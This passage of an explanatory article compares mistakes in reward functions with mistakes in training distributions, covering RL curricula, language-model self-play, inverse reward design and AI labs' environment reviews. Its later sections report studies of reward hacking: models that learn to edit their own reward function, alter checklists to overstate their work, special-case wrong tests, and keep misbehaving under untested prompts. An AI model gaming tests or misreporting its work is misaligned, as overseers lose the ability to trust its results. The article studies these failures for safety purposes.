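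Shaping might still affect which policy training finds. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents are more likely to learn a proxy if it gives more frequent feedback than the true goal, as keys did in their version of Keys and Chests. If so, a sparse reward could make agents more likely to learn proxies, and a good bonus for progress towards the true goal could make them less likely to. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this. A bad bonus would do the opposite, for example by rewarding the mouse directly for picking up keys, which would write the proxy into the reward.

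The case for regret-based curricula assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels they select, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues state explicitly. Designers usually check a reward in ordinary situations, so they are likely to miss mistakes in unusual ones. Suppose that in one layout in a thousand, the shelf is loose and the arm can set off its sensor at step 5 by knocking it. With γ at 0.98, this earns about 0.90, whereas putting the block on the shelf at step 50 earns 0.36. Under random sampling, learning to knock the shelf would raise the arm's average return by only about 0.0005, so the arm may never learn it. But an arm that behaves as intended has a regret of 0.54 in this layout, so a teacher that maximises regret would keep presenting the layout until the arm learned to knock the shelf.

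Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite that uncertainty. Another option is to let the agent ask a supervisor what to do. Trinh and colleagues tried this in CoinRun, and it consistently improved performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after making a mistake.

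## Do the same problems appear in the training of language models?

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text that people have written. Developers then often train it further by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding it when a program confirms that it has solved a maths or coding problem. Good problems with known answers are scarce, so some researchers have the model write its own, which is a form of asymmetric self-play. The problems the model writes determine what it learns to solve, just as Alice's targets determined what Bob practised.

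### How a model trains on its own problems

Zhao and colleagues introduced one such method, Absolute Zero, in 2025, and later studies have built on it. A single language model plays two roles, using a different prompt for each. The proposer writes problems and the solver answers them. In a version studied by Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) in *Survive or Collapse*, one round works like this:

1. The proposer writes a short Python function and an input for it.
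2. A computer runs the function on the input and records the output.
3. A filter decides whether the problem enters the pool of training problems.
4. The solver sees the function and the input, and makes 16 attempts to predict the output.
5. Each attempt earns 1 if it matches the recorded output and 0 otherwise.
6. The proposer earns more the less often the solver succeeds.
7. The learning algorithm updates the model using both rewards.

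The solver's reward is a plain success test, but the proposer needs a different one. In Absolute Zero, it is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The proposer earns 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one it gets right seven times. This reward applies only to problems that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all. Without that restriction, impossible problems would earn the most, as they do for a teacher that looks for the levels with the lowest return.

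The designer presumably wants a model that reasons better in general, and neither reward measures that. *CompassPlay* (2026) reran Absolute Zero's method three times on a 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy rose from 46.6% to 56.9% on three coding benchmarks, and from 40.5% to 47.7% on five maths benchmarks, although the model practised only on coding. A single run that trained only the solver reached 55.0% and 48.0%, so the proposer's reward added about two points on coding and nothing on maths. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from practice on problems with checked answers, which supports the case for a simple success test.

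### When the majority decides what is correct

A computer can't always check the answer to a word problem, so *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the true answer with a majority vote. The solver answers each question four times. Attempts that match the most common answer earn 1 and the others earn 0. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the attempts agree, and 0 otherwise. For coding problems, the proposer also writes five tests, and the solver earns the fraction of them that its program passes.

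Scoring answers by majority vote changes the reward itself. If three of four attempts make the same mistake and the fourth is correct, the three wrong attempts earn 1 and the correct one earns nothing. In one example from the paper, the solver had to compute 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which is about 235.7. It rounded 3.69 down to 3 partway through and answered 235. If most of its attempts had done the same, 235 would have earned the reward. Chen and colleagues warn that the method cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently.

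Accuracy still improved on all three benchmarks, from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication, from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations, and from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming problems. Majority voting can work if the model is already right more often than it makes any particular mistake.

But these gains are weaker evidence for majority voting than they seem. Rewarding the solver only for putting its answer in the right format, whether or not the answer was correct, raised accuracy on linear equations to 55.3%, which was about 70% of the gain with majority voting. Chen and colleagues also report the best test score from each run's 100 training steps, which favours the trained models. When they never updated the proposer, the solver still reached 93.4% on multiplication and 56.3% on linear equations.

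### What happens without a filter

Pu and colleagues tested whether the reward or the choice of training problems matters more for keeping this kind of training stable. They used a model with 4 billion parameters and varied three things. They rewarded the solver either for correct answers or for agreement between its attempts. Under the agreement reward, an answer given in 12 of 16 attempts earned 0.75 whether or not it was right. For the proposer, they measured a problem's difficulty against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. Finally, they turned on or off the filter that let a problem into the pool only if its program ran and gave the same output twice.

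The experiment used Python programs and a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one whole-number output. The table gives accuracy after training. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the artificial language.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Output used for the proposer's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correctness | True | 0.71 | 0.61 |
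| On | Agreement | True | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Correctness | True | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Correctness | Claimed | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, whatever the reward, every model trained with the filter improved and every model trained without it collapsed. When the reward was for agreement, the solver learned to give the same answer on every attempt, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, it was earning nearly the full reward with almost no correct answers. Pu and colleagues call the collapse irreversible. Their algorithm learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, so it has nothing to learn from once all the attempts agree and earn the same reward.

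The solvers rewarded for correctness failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output varied between runs or depended on details such as how Python displays decimals. A reward for matching one recorded output then gave the solver very little information. This is a better explanation for why the solver stopped learning than for why its accuracy fell so far below where it started.

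Removing the filter changes which problems the solver trains on but not its reward rule, so the Python results are strong evidence that an unchanged reward isn't enough. Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. The results in the artificial language, where every problem had a definite answer, complicate this conclusion. Without a filter, solvers rewarded for correctness stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement got worse, so a correct reward did protect the solver there. The filter also depends on running the programs, so even the models rewarded only for agreement benefited indirectly from an outside check.

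In one pair of runs, with no filter and a solver rewarded for agreement, training surprisingly collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used the true output than when it used the claimed one. Pu and colleagues think the true-output reward led the proposer to write cleaner problems, which made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. So a more accurate reward for one role can speed up the failure of the other. The effect may not be general, though, because on the artificial language the model trained with the true-output reward ended up more accurate, at 0.38 compared with 0.18.

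A filter also has to be strict. In an experiment with a solver rewarded for agreement, Pu and colleagues let through a random share of the problems that should have failed the filter. Accuracy on Python was 0.651 with 20% let through, but 0.004 with 40%. An average over a wider mix of tests stayed slightly above its starting value even at 40%, so a designer who looked only at that average would have missed the collapse.

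Loosening the filter after the model had learned something still hurt accuracy. In one run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then let through 5% of the failed problems. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the filter stayed strict throughout.

### Proof as the checker

Formal verification is a much stronger check than running a program once or twice. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) had a model write specifications, which state mathematically which inputs a program must accept and what its output must satisfy. The solver then wrote a program and a proof that it met the specification, and a tool called Verus checked the proof. If Verus accepts the proof, the program meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas tests cover only a few.

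The proposer received no reward in this method. Wilf and colleagues showed it earlier problems labelled by how often the solver had succeeded on them, then asked for equal numbers of new easy, medium, hard and impossible problems. This gave them only partial control over difficulty. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% of attempts at problems meant to be hard. They trained the solver only on programs that passed verification.

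The model started with 274 problems and added its own. It solved 25.3% of the problems in one benchmark on the first attempt and 16.2% in another, while a model trained without the self-made problems scored 11.0% on both. When the researchers kept the self-made problems but trained on every answer unchecked, the scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, so the extra problems helped only when answers were checked.

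These results support keeping a strict success test and changing what the model practises on. But the proof shows only that the program meets the specification, which may not match what its author intended. For example, a program that always returns an empty list would meet a specification that requires only a sorted list. In self-play, the model writes the specification, so a person may never have considered whether it describes a useful program.

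Even small gaps in a checker can change what a model learns. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a model that learned to explain decisions by citing the features responsible for them. With a checker that scored explanations exactly, the average score on new cases rose from 0.73 to 0.87 over two runs. When a weaker checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, the model learned to add irrelevant ones, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered.

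In the same experiments, a reward that depended only on the outcome was too sparse, and the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps. The checker's errors may also go unnoticed, since *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that rising rewards can hide a growing share of wrong answers that the checker accepts.

### Choosing problems that help

Difficulty is a poor guide to whether a problem is worth solving, since two equally hard problems can teach different skills. *CompassPlay* rewards the proposer for problems that should help the solver on a chosen reference set. It calculates how the model's weights would need to change to make a verified solution to the new problem more likely, then does the same for the reference solutions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between these two directions of change, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at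 right angles.

In one experiment, the reference set was 32 maths problems, but the model still practised only on coding problems. The new reward raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on maths compared with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. The maths gain is less certain because results varied considerably between the three runs.

The 32 problems became part of the specification. Choosing different ones would change which problems the proposer was rewarded for, even if the solver's success test stayed the same. This isn't necessarily a drawback, because a short list of examples is easier to inspect than the full range of problems a proposer might write. Having the designer choose the examples resembles SAMPLR's requirement that the designer supply the real frequency of ice.

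A reward for the proposer can also fail in the same way as a shaped reward. In a second experiment, the model proved theorems, and a program checked every proof. The proposer saw a theorem the solver had already proved, and earned a reward for writing new ones whose proofs would train the model in a similar direction. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems it wrote were near-copies of the one it had seen, many with only the names changed. The accepted proofs were valid, but the solver was practising on what it already knew.

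The researchers reduced copying to below 0.5% by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem differed from the original. With this correction, the model proved 2,031 of the 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 using the difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. The researchers ran each method only once.

Some designers have added reward shaping to self-play. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, trained a model to turn descriptions of planning problems into mathematical models and code. Optimization software finds the correct answer, but the model still earns partial credit if its code runs and gives the wrong answer, and 0.1 if its code doesn't run. The proposer earns more for problems whose variables and constraints are closely connected.

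Partial credit can favour the wrong answer. Suppose code earns 1 if its result is right, 0.5 if it runs but gives the wrong result, and 0.1 if it crashes. A simple program that always runs and is always wrong earns 0.5. A better program that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise crashes earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46 on average, so training should favour the simple one. If only right results earned credit, the simple program would score 0 and the better one 0.4.

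Potential-based shaping, the form guaranteed to be safe, can't supply this kind of partial credit if the whole answer counts as one action, as Chen and colleagues assume. Every answer to a question would then get the same bonus, −Φ(s₀), whether it is right or wrong.

### Correct answers, wrong lesson

Language models can exploit flaws in their tests, which is called reward hacking. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a curriculum of increasingly gameable tasks with flawed rewards. According to *Honesty to Subterfuge*, such training can lead models to edit their own reward function or alter a checklist to make it look as though they had done more. The curriculum extended what the models had learned to more serious cheating. *Honesty to Subterfuge* also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could exploit tasks without such a curriculum, by reflecting repeatedly on their earlier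 attempts, although researchers often assume that training must have rewarded this behavior.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a model could learn to hack from training data without a single hack in it. They used coding problems that came with tests, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might expect 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. An honest solution fails this test, while a hack adds a special case to pass it. The experiment had four steps:

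1. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this required special cases. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They generated ten answers per problem and kept only honest solutions, checking them with another model and partly by hand.
3. They removed the instruction about special cases and trained GPT-4o-mini to reproduce the honest answers, including the reasoning before the code.
4. They tested it on new problems from the same collection.

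The trained model hacked significantly more often than before. When the researchers kept the original instruction during training, the same answers made it hack less often. The difference seems to come from the reasoning in the answers. Half of the honest answers mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Without the instruction, the model was learning to think about passing tests without being asked to.

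This result counts against the claim that correct rewards are enough. It isn't an example of goal misgeneralization, because the training and test problems came from the same distribution. Every final answer was right, but training also reinforced how the model had reached those answers. Copying relabeled successes in robotics has a similar weakness.

Azarbal and colleagues also trained other models on the same answers. After this training, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, hacked less. All of them hacked more than when trained with the original instruction. The effect is therefore not limited to models trained on their own answers.

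The evidence is still narrow. The training set had only 146 answers, and the model learned by imitation rather than from a reward. The researchers hadn't trained a model on the code without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the reasoning was responsible. They also think this almost certainly isn't why today's leading models hack.

### Changing the prompt instead of the reward

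Azarbal and colleagues made the training prompt more innocent than the one that had produced the answers, a change they call "re-contextualization". The opposite change can reduce hacking. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) started with flawed training data and added an instruction to the prompt asking for the behaviour they didn't want. If the example solutions passed only the visible test, the training prompt asked for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. They left this instruction out when they used the model.

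Their explanation is that training puts less pressure on the model to hack by default if the prompt already asks for hacking. This is similar to goal relabeling, since the example solution fails as a general program but does what the new prompt asks for.

All four inoculation prompts reduced hacking when the training data consisted entirely of hacks, and two of them left the model writing more correct solutions than before training. Wichers and colleagues also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Prompts that strongly brought out the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked best, so designers can use this to choose between prompts.

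The method depends heavily on wording. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to prompts during training worked well to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. The experiments used imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Wichers and colleagues suggest a version for reinforcement learning in which the model answers the ordinary prompt, and training then pairs its answer with the inoculation prompt. That would leave the reward unchanged and alter only the prompt that the algorithm associates with each answer.

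Inoculation may also hide a behaviour without removing it. Training on insecure code can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Tan and colleagues had found that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts made this less likely in standard tests. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models trained this way still misbehaved under several other prompts, including harmless ones. A designer who tests an inoculated model only with its usual prompt could therefore miss the bad behaviour.

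## Which mistakes are easier to find, those in the reward or those in the training distribution?

A reward function is often a short formula or a few lines of code, so a designer can read all of it and sometimes find a mistake without training an agent. In the humanoid experiment, for instance, anyone who compares the shaping bonus with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) can see that the bonus leaves out the discount factor.

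A training distribution is harder to read. It depends on the simulator's defaults, the code that generates levels and, in adaptive curricula and self-play, what the agents have learned so far. Designers therefore mostly inspect samples. If one level in 1,000 has a fault, a designer who checks 200 random levels has an 18% chance of seeing one, and would need to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If the distribution leaves out a situation, no sample will contain it, so the designer has to notice that it is missing.

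The training return may not reveal either kind of mistake. The bicycle agent earned a high return while riding in circles. In the fruit game, the agent that learned to eat apples earned the best possible return under the skewed curriculum, but not in use. The bicycle's designers could find their mistake by counting how often the agent reached the goal in those training episodes. But in the fruit game, the same kind of count would have shown the agent choosing correctly 80% of the time, and only the real mix of levels would have exposed the problem.

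So far, mistakes in the reward look easier to find. But this assumes that designers understand the rewards they read.

### Four numbers that experts got wrong

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how well people write rewards. Their small grid game has food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

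Thirty people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each person's reward and compared its performance with that of the best policy under a plain reward for not being hungry. When the food and water were close together, 83% of the rewards passed this test, but only 47% passed when the two were as far apart as possible. At least 11 of the 30 experts had therefore written a reward that passed in some layouts but not in others.

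One expert's reward gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 on most steps without ever eating, though the reward looks reasonable. If the food is three steps away, the agent has a 73% chance (0.9³) of getting there before it becomes thirsty again. If the food is nine steps away, the chance is only 39%, and the best policy under this reward is to stay by the water. The expert had said during the session that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea for this reason.

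Most of the experts (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each situation was. Only 30% mentioned that the algorithm adds up rewards over time, which makes staying by the water attractive. Almost all (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn without it.

Trial and error caused another problem that reading the reward wouldn't reveal. Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents avoided hunger during training. The rankings with the discount factor γ at 0.99 and at 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. One reward scored about 13,000 fed steps with γ at 0.99 and about 94,000 with γ at 0.8. A designer who tunes a reward until it works may therefore have tuned it to one set of training choices.

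The experts' own rewards also showed overfitting. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than the one they submitted. This is a fairly lenient definition of overfitting, since a better result with one algorithm is enough, and the study covers only one game. But designing rewards by trial and error is common. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had done so for their latest reward.

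Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. Designers can then use the first version to test the second. Booth and colleagues could detect so many faulty rewards because they had a clear measure of success, a game small enough to solve exactly, and a complete list of the 12 layouts. Many of the faulty rewards would have passed without the harder layouts, so finding these mistakes in the reward also required the right set of situations.

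### What a written reward is evidence of

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, but only in the environments she had in mind when she wrote it. In the paper's main example, a designer expects a robot to cross grass and dirt, and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while avoiding grass. The robot later encounters lava. The reward relies on a classifier that identifies the terrain, and because that classifier was never trained on lava, the reward there is arbitrary. Even a short reward function can be hard to check by reading if it depends on a learned component.

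The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour she likes in the training environment. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the expected return, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around, giving the probability of each possible true reward once the written one is known.

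Suppose the training map has a dirt route that takes six steps and a grass route that takes four. The designer writes a reward that sends the robot along the dirt. There are three candidates for what she really wants:

- **A:** every step costs 1, and every step on grass costs 1 more.
- **B:** the same as A, but every step on lava also costs 10 more.
- **C:** every step costs 1, whatever the terrain.

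Under A and B, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −8. Under C, they are worth −6 and −4. If the designer had to choose between a reward that leads to dirt and one that leads to grass, and β is 1, she would choose the first with probability

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.88

under A or B, and about 0.12 under C. If all three candidates were equally likely at first, A and B now have a probability of about 47% each and C has about 6%. The written reward is therefore good evidence that she dislikes grass, but it can't distinguish A from B because the training map has no lava.

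Suppose the robot has to choose between a six-step route with two steps on lava and a nine-step detour on dirt. If it takes the written reward literally, with no penalty for lava, it chooses the shorter route. Averaged over the three candidate rewards, however, that route scores about −15 and the detour scores −9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also have the robot plan cautiously, giving extra weight to possible bad outcomes. In their simulated grid worlds, these robots avoided lava even when nobody had given them a way to label it as lava. But the same caution could keep a robot away from harmless things it hasn't seen before.

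The calculation needs the training environment and a set of possible true rewards that includes the relevant one. Without candidate B, the robot would have no reason to avoid lava. The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out what the robot would do under every reward the designer might have written. One approximation treats the robot's training behaviour as a set of demonstrations by the designer and infers a reward from them. A higher β then corresponds to more demonstrations.

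Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan extended inverse reward design in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018). The designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the algorithm combines them as evidence about a single true reward. This would suit the food-and-water game, where many experts' rewards worked in one layout but not in another. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design. They also point to a 2021 tool by He and Dragan that searches for environments where a reward encourages the wrong behaviour, so that the designer can revise the reward.

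### Choices outside the reward

Robotics researchers also make many choices that someone reading the reward wouldn't see. In *Position*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) extend the term "environment shaping" to cover all the choices that make a task easier to learn, including the reward, the starting states, the conditions that end an episode, what the agent observes, and how its actions control the motors.

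They tested how much these choices matter in three tasks from a popular set of robotics benchmarks: a hand that manipulates an object (AllegroHand), a humanoid, and a four-legged robot called Anymal. They removed one choice at a time, trained a policy, and tested it in an environment without any of the shaping. Higher scores in the table are better, but the scales differ between tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

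| Change to training | AllegroHand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Raw motor commands as actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Raw simulator state as observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early end to episodes | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| One starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| One goal state | 141,155 | not tested | −2,516 |

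For the humanoid, removing the reward shaping hurt performance much less than changing the actions or observations, or letting episodes continue after a fall. For AllegroHand, using one starting state was as bad as using a sparse reward. Training it on one goal more than tripled its score, probably because the test also used one goal. Park and colleagues write that ending episodes early helped in all three tasks, but their figures show no benefit for Anymal.

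Some of these choices affect which situations the agent practises. The humanoid's episodes normally end when its torso drops below a certain height, which speeds up learning but leaves little practice at getting up. Starting states can also be hard to describe. Engineers may place a four-legged robot on rough ground by letting it walk off a flat patch, or fill a bin with clutter by dropping objects from a height. The simulated physics then determines the distribution of starting states, so a reviewer has no formula to check.

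The distribution in use is even harder to describe. Park and colleagues give the example of an overloaded dishwasher, which would be almost impossible to model in full. They suggest modeling a few particular dishwashers, which is easier, and using some to design the training environment and others only for testing. The tests leave out the shaping, so they can expose a policy that has learned an altered task, but they will miss any problem that doesn't arise in the modeled dishwashers.

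Fixing one choice at a time may not work either. Park and colleagues used a language model to redesign parts of Anymal's training. The score was 0.986 when the model changed only the reward and 0.967 when it changed only the observations, which matched the human design's 0.973. When it changed both together, the score fell to 0.196.

### Matching tests to mistakes

Some mistakes can be found on paper or in ordinary training episodes, while others appear only when the agent is tested on new levels or with new partners or opponents.

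| Mistake | Test that can expose it | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus changes the best policy | Check its formula, and compare return with success rate | The reward and training episodes |
| The success test leaves something out | Watch successful attempts | Training episodes |
| The reward suits only one algorithm | Retrain with another algorithm and measure plain success | The training environment |
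| Relabeling makes luck look like skill | Compare predicted returns with actual ones | New episodes in the training environment |
| Something hidden has the wrong frequency | Compare its frequency with real data | Data from use |
| A situation is missing | Test in separately collected environments | Examples from use |
| Agents rely on private conventions | Cross-play, or play with people | New partners |
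| Self-play leaves a weakness | Train an attacker against a fixed copy of the agent | New opponents |
| The agent has learned a proxy goal | Test in distinguishing levels | Levels where the goals differ |

Finding mistakes in the training distribution mostly requires evidence from outside training, but relabeling is an exception. In the ten-room example, a designer could command a few dozen jumps in the training environment and discover that HER overrates the jump. Designers also don't have to guess every missing situation. The program that attacked KataGo found the ring positions by searching for ways to win, but such a search is possible only if a simulator can produce the situations that matter.

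Adding a missing situation to training can be easier than fixing a bad reward. Once CoinRun's designers know that the coin is always in the same place, they can move it in a few percent of the levels without changing the reward. If the agent can recognise the new situation and its network is large enough, its best behaviour elsewhere stays the same. A new penalty in the reward applies everywhere, so the designer must check that it doesn't cause problems in situations that were fine before. But a penalty for breaking blocks covers every layout, even those the designer never thought of, while added examples may fix only the cases they contain, as happened with KataGo's ring positions.

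### Reviewing training environments for language models

AI companies now review training environments as well as rewards. For a language model, an environment typically combines tasks, tools and a program that grades the results, so it can contain both kinds of mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated review of every environment before and during training runs. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped changing any environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

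This is Anthropic's own account, but it includes failures of the review. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Other faults went undetected. After security incidents in the summer, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August.

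OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines also recommend checking training data by hand and with AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines propose adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their tests. They are part of a plan for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced them.

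Checking environments one at a time can reveal a grader that accepts a cheat, but it works less well for finding what a whole collection teaches or leaves out. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that didn't mention one. The model had picked up the habit in environments whose prompts included a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.
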